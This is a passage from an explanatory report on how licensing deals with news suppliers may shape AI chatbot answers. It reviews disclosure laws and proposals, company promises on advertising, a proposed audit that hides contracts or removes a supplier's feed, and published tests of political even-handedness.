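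The FTC may apply a similar idea to all AI products. In July, it proposed a policy statement warning that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort answers for undisclosed ideological purposes (FTC, 2026). *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives" and notes that prominent disclosure could reduce a company's liability. Secretly ranking content partners higher might count as serving such an objective, though the FTC's examples concern politics and state laws. The FTC does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

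A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives deals with suppliers more directly, perhaps by accident. Its purpose is to reveal paid sponsorship, such as a loan that a chatbot recommends because the lender paid, according to *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026). But the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would also require a notice when an answer uses retrieved text or fine-tuning data that a third party provided under a "commercial arrangement", a term that covers exchanges of money or data that influence an answer, whoever pays. Read literally, the bill would require a notice on every answer that draws on a licensed news article.

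Such a notice could make users distrust better sources. An answer based on a licensed newspaper would need one, while an answer based on state media that anyone can copy for free would not. Companies might also avoid the newspaper to keep their answers free of notices. It would be better to require a notice only where the contract affects the article's rank.

The bill would also make companies keep a register of commercial arrangements that influence answers. Users could ask whether any of these arrangements applied to an answer, but the register would be internal, so researchers couldn't use it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

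### Nutrition labels and collective licences

IPPR argues that AI companies make "invisible editorial choices" about the news. It proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show what kinds of sources went into an answer, such as professional journalism or peer-reviewed research. It also wants publishers to be able to negotiate licences together, so that large publishers that can get their own deals don't displace small and local outlets in AI answers.

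A label could give users more information than a list of links. On an answer about rent control, for example, it might show that three of the five source articles came from one paid supplier and that two of those were reprints. Perhaps few users would act on this, since people in Yang's data showed no clear preference for answers with better sources. Labels might still help journalists and researchers, who could collect thousands of them and look for patterns.

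Collective licensing addresses the cause of some of the inequality. If every newspaper can join on the same terms, as in the scheme that Yahoo joined in November, having a licence no longer distinguishes large publishers from small ones. But collective licensing doesn't guarantee equal ranking.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's media treaty | In force, but its application to chatbots is unclear | Admission, rank and disclosure of criteria |
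| UK fair ranking rule | Takes effect on 17 December | Rank and disclosure of criteria |
| UK publisher rule | In force, with some controls still to come | Admission and disclosure of sources |
| EU training-data summaries | In force for new models | Disclosure |
| US order on federal purchases | In force | Framing by the developer |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | Framing by the developer, possibly rank |
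| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Bill before Congress | Disclosure |
| Nutrition labels | Proposed by IPPR | Disclosure |
| Collective licensing | Proposed by IPPR; a private scheme exists | Admission |

Disclosure, equal treatment and audits do not address which facts a supplier chooses to include in its articles. A law regulating that choice would interfere with press freedom, so the assistant has to compensate by using other sources.

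### What companies promise about advertisers and partners

When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence answers. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Markey, it also committed to keeping advertisements separate from answers, labelling them clearly and keeping them away from topics such as health and politics. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper from the advertising-industry body NAI, reports that by May some users of the free version saw labelled advertisements outside the answer, such as one for Volkswagen below a reply about cars.

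OpenAI's public statements about content partners are much less specific:

| Question | Advertisers | Content partners |
|---|---|---|
| Can the contract affect the answer? | OpenAI promises that it won't | OpenAI guarantees nobody a placement but doesn't list its ranking factors |
| Is the material separate from the answer? | Yes | No, the answer draws on it |
| What does the user see? | A label marking it as sponsored | The publisher's name and a link |
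| Does it appear on political questions? | OpenAI promises that it won't | Yes |

OpenAI can't promise that partners have no influence, because an answer has to draw on some text. But it could promise that a licence never affects an article's rank. This would be equivalent to its promise about advertisements, and auditors could test it.

Some partner content also has its own commercial purpose. Publishers often earn a commission when a reader buys a product through a link in a buying guide. Consumer advice dominated licensed publishers' citations in OtterlyAI and PressRanger's count. If ChatGPT recommends a laptop because a licensed guide does, a commission may have indirectly influenced ChatGPT's recommendation, even though no advertiser paid OpenAI.

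Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising and that advertisers would not influence its answers. That promise doesn't cover suppliers such as the AP.

### An audit with and without one feed

Unlike an outsider, an AI company can switch off one supplier's feed and leave everything else unchanged. An audit would put the same questions to three versions of the assistant, all with the same model and a frozen copy of the retrieval pool. The first is the version the public uses. The second keeps the supplier's articles but hides the contract from the ranking system and the model, which would reveal any preference for partners. The third removes the articles, which would show how much the assistant depends on the supplier's text.

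Models also vary their answers by chance, so the auditors should run the normal version twice to measure that variation. They would then break each answer into single claims, count its links, and have people rate its stance without knowing which version produced it.

Suppose the auditors test the invented Courier's contract with 1,000 political questions, of which 200 concern housing. They find:

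| Measure | Normal version, repeated | Contract hidden | Articles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers whose main claims differ from the first normal run | 8% | 10% | 19% |
| Stance score on rent control | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| The Courier's share of links | 12% | 10% | 0% |

effect of the contract on claims = 10 − 8 = 2 percentage points

effect of the articles on claims = 19 − 10 = 9 percentage points

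The margin of error for these differences is about 3 points, so the effect of the contract could be due to chance, while the effect of the articles is probably real. In this example, the contract brought the Courier more links but hardly changed what the assistant told people. The articles made the answers more hostile to rent control. The remedy would be to add other sources, because a ban on favouring partners would change almost nothing.

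A difference between the versions is not necessarily a fault. If the assistant makes more errors without the Courier's articles, the feed was improving its answers. The auditors should therefore check whether the changed claims are true.

A test that hides the contract may also miss an indirect advantage. A feed delivers clean text without menus or advertisements, and a ranking system might place it higher for that reason. For articles that are free to read, the auditors could replace the feed's copy with a crawled copy of the same page and see whether the article's rank falls.

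The audit measures the effect of retrieving a supplier's text, but not the effect of training on it. Measuring the effect of training would require a second model trained without that text. This would be very expensive for a leading model, but a company could do it with a small model or repeat only the post-training.

### Who could run it

The company could run the audit immediately, but an outside auditor would be more credible because the company has an interest in the result. The auditor would need a test copy of the assistant that lets it hide or remove suppliers, a record of the passages retrieved for each answer with their ranking scores, and any contract clauses about prominence. The auditor would not need the model's weights or the price of the deal. It should also choose the questions and keep them secret until the test, so the company can't prepare for them.

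The CMA is in the best position to demand such an audit. Google must regularly report to the CMA on how it complies with the ranking rule, and the CMA can use formal powers to get more evidence. The rule doesn't require an audit like this one, but a comparison with the contracts hidden would be the most direct evidence of whether Google follows the rule.

A publisher could run part of the test without the AI company's help. It could randomly choose half of its new free articles to send through the feed, while leaving all of them open to the company's crawler. If ChatGPT cited 9% of the articles in the feed and 6% of the others, the feed would have raised the citation rate by half. The publisher's contract would have to allow this. The test would miss any bonus that applies to the publisher's whole website, because both halves would receive it.

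Researchers can describe an assistant's choice of sources using only the ordinary API. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every evening for a week in May 2025, and compared the results with Google News.

| System | Average number of different outlets per topic |
|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 |
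| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 |

The gap between Gemini and Google News could be chance, but the other two models clearly showed fewer outlets. GPT-4o mini also favoured right-leaning outlets and those rated highly for factual accuracy more than Google News did. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contracts. Regular audits of this kind could still provide a baseline for comparing models before and after contracts.

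### Company tests of political even-handedness

AI companies already test their models for political bias, but mostly without looking at sources. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with neutral, liberal or conservative wording. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. OpenAI left out web search because separate systems find and select the sources, so the test couldn't detect the influence of retrieved articles.

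In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that other researchers can also use. It consists of 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and thorough. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-5.

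An independent test with stricter criteria gave much lower scores. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and to criticise matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular laws and movements. An AI judge looked for 38 techniques that can favour one side, such as adding caveats to only one answer. Another score measured how helpful the answers were.

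| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Consistency and helpfulness both need to be measured because a model that hedges every answer is consistent but useless. After further training on about 1,000 prompts, a small Qwen model improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness, better than all the commercial models tested. A company therefore doesn't have to choose between the two.

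These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the requests and criteria differ. Both tests examine how a model responds and do not show where it gets its facts. A model could score 100% and still take every fact about rent control from one newspaper. Auditors could measure the effect of a supplier's feed by running the paired requests with web search on, once with the feed and once without it. If consistency fell from 60% without the feed to 50% with it, the feed would be making the answers less even-handed.

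### Balance, evidence and payment

Epistemic neutrality is the aim of making answers reflect the evidence rather than who paid, who was paid or who supplied the most text. Tests of even-handedness measure whether a model treats two sides alike. Neutrality and even-handedness conflict when the evidence favours one side, as with the measles vaccine, and they can also conflict on less settled questions. If 32 of 40 equally good studies find that congestion charges reduce traffic and eight find no effect, an answer in proportion to the evidence would give the first finding more weight.

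Whether a congestion charge is fair to drivers on low incomes depends partly on values, so counting studies can't settle it. A balanced account of the arguments is more useful here than proportion.

Indifference to payment is a further aim, and it can appear to conflict with following the evidence. If the best study of congestion charges is behind a paywall, an assistant with a licence may give a different and better answer than one without. The company shouldn't ignore the study just to seem independent. Indifference to payment should therefore mean that the same text gets the same weight whether or not its supplier has a contract:

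weight of a text with a contract = weight of the same text without one

The version of the audit that hides the contract tests this. An assistant can pass this version even if its answers change a lot when the articles are removed.

Balance can also conflict with treating paid and unpaid sources alike. A company whose sources lean left might license a conservative newspaper to correct this, and instruct its assistant to use that newspaper more. The answers would become more balanced because the company favoured a paid supplier. This could be reasonable, but users should be able to find out about it.

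### Whether neutrality is possible

There is a good argument that no answer can be neutral. An answer about congestion charges has to start with something, which might be traffic, air quality or local shops' takings, and each choice helps somebody's case even if every fact is true. In *Ensuring News Quality in Platformized News Ecosystems*, Schneiders and Stark (2025) argue that giving every view the same weight is neither possible nor useful. They add that standards for news quality depend on what one thinks democracy requires. Emotional language, for example, can seem less objective under one theory of democracy and more accessible under another.

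The FTC's proposal has met similar objections. The law firm ZwillGen argues that regulators can't coherently apply "accurate" as a standard for AI answers. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by requiring the FTC to judge which answers are accurate enough. The order on federal purchases has the same weakness, since the government that buys the models also decides what counts as ideological.

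These arguments are convincing against any official certificate of neutrality. They are much weaker against a check on payment, because auditors only need to see whether the answer changes when the contract is hidden, which they can do without knowing what a neutral answer would look like. People who disagree about the right verdict in a trial can still agree that the judge must not own shares in the defendant, and they can look up who owns the shares. Similarly, a landlord and a tenant who disagree about rent control could accept the same audit of the Courier's contract.

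A company could pass the audit every year with a biased assistant. It could license only newspapers that share its political views, then rank all articles without regard to contracts. The bias would lie in its choice of suppliers, which the public could examine only if the company published a full list.
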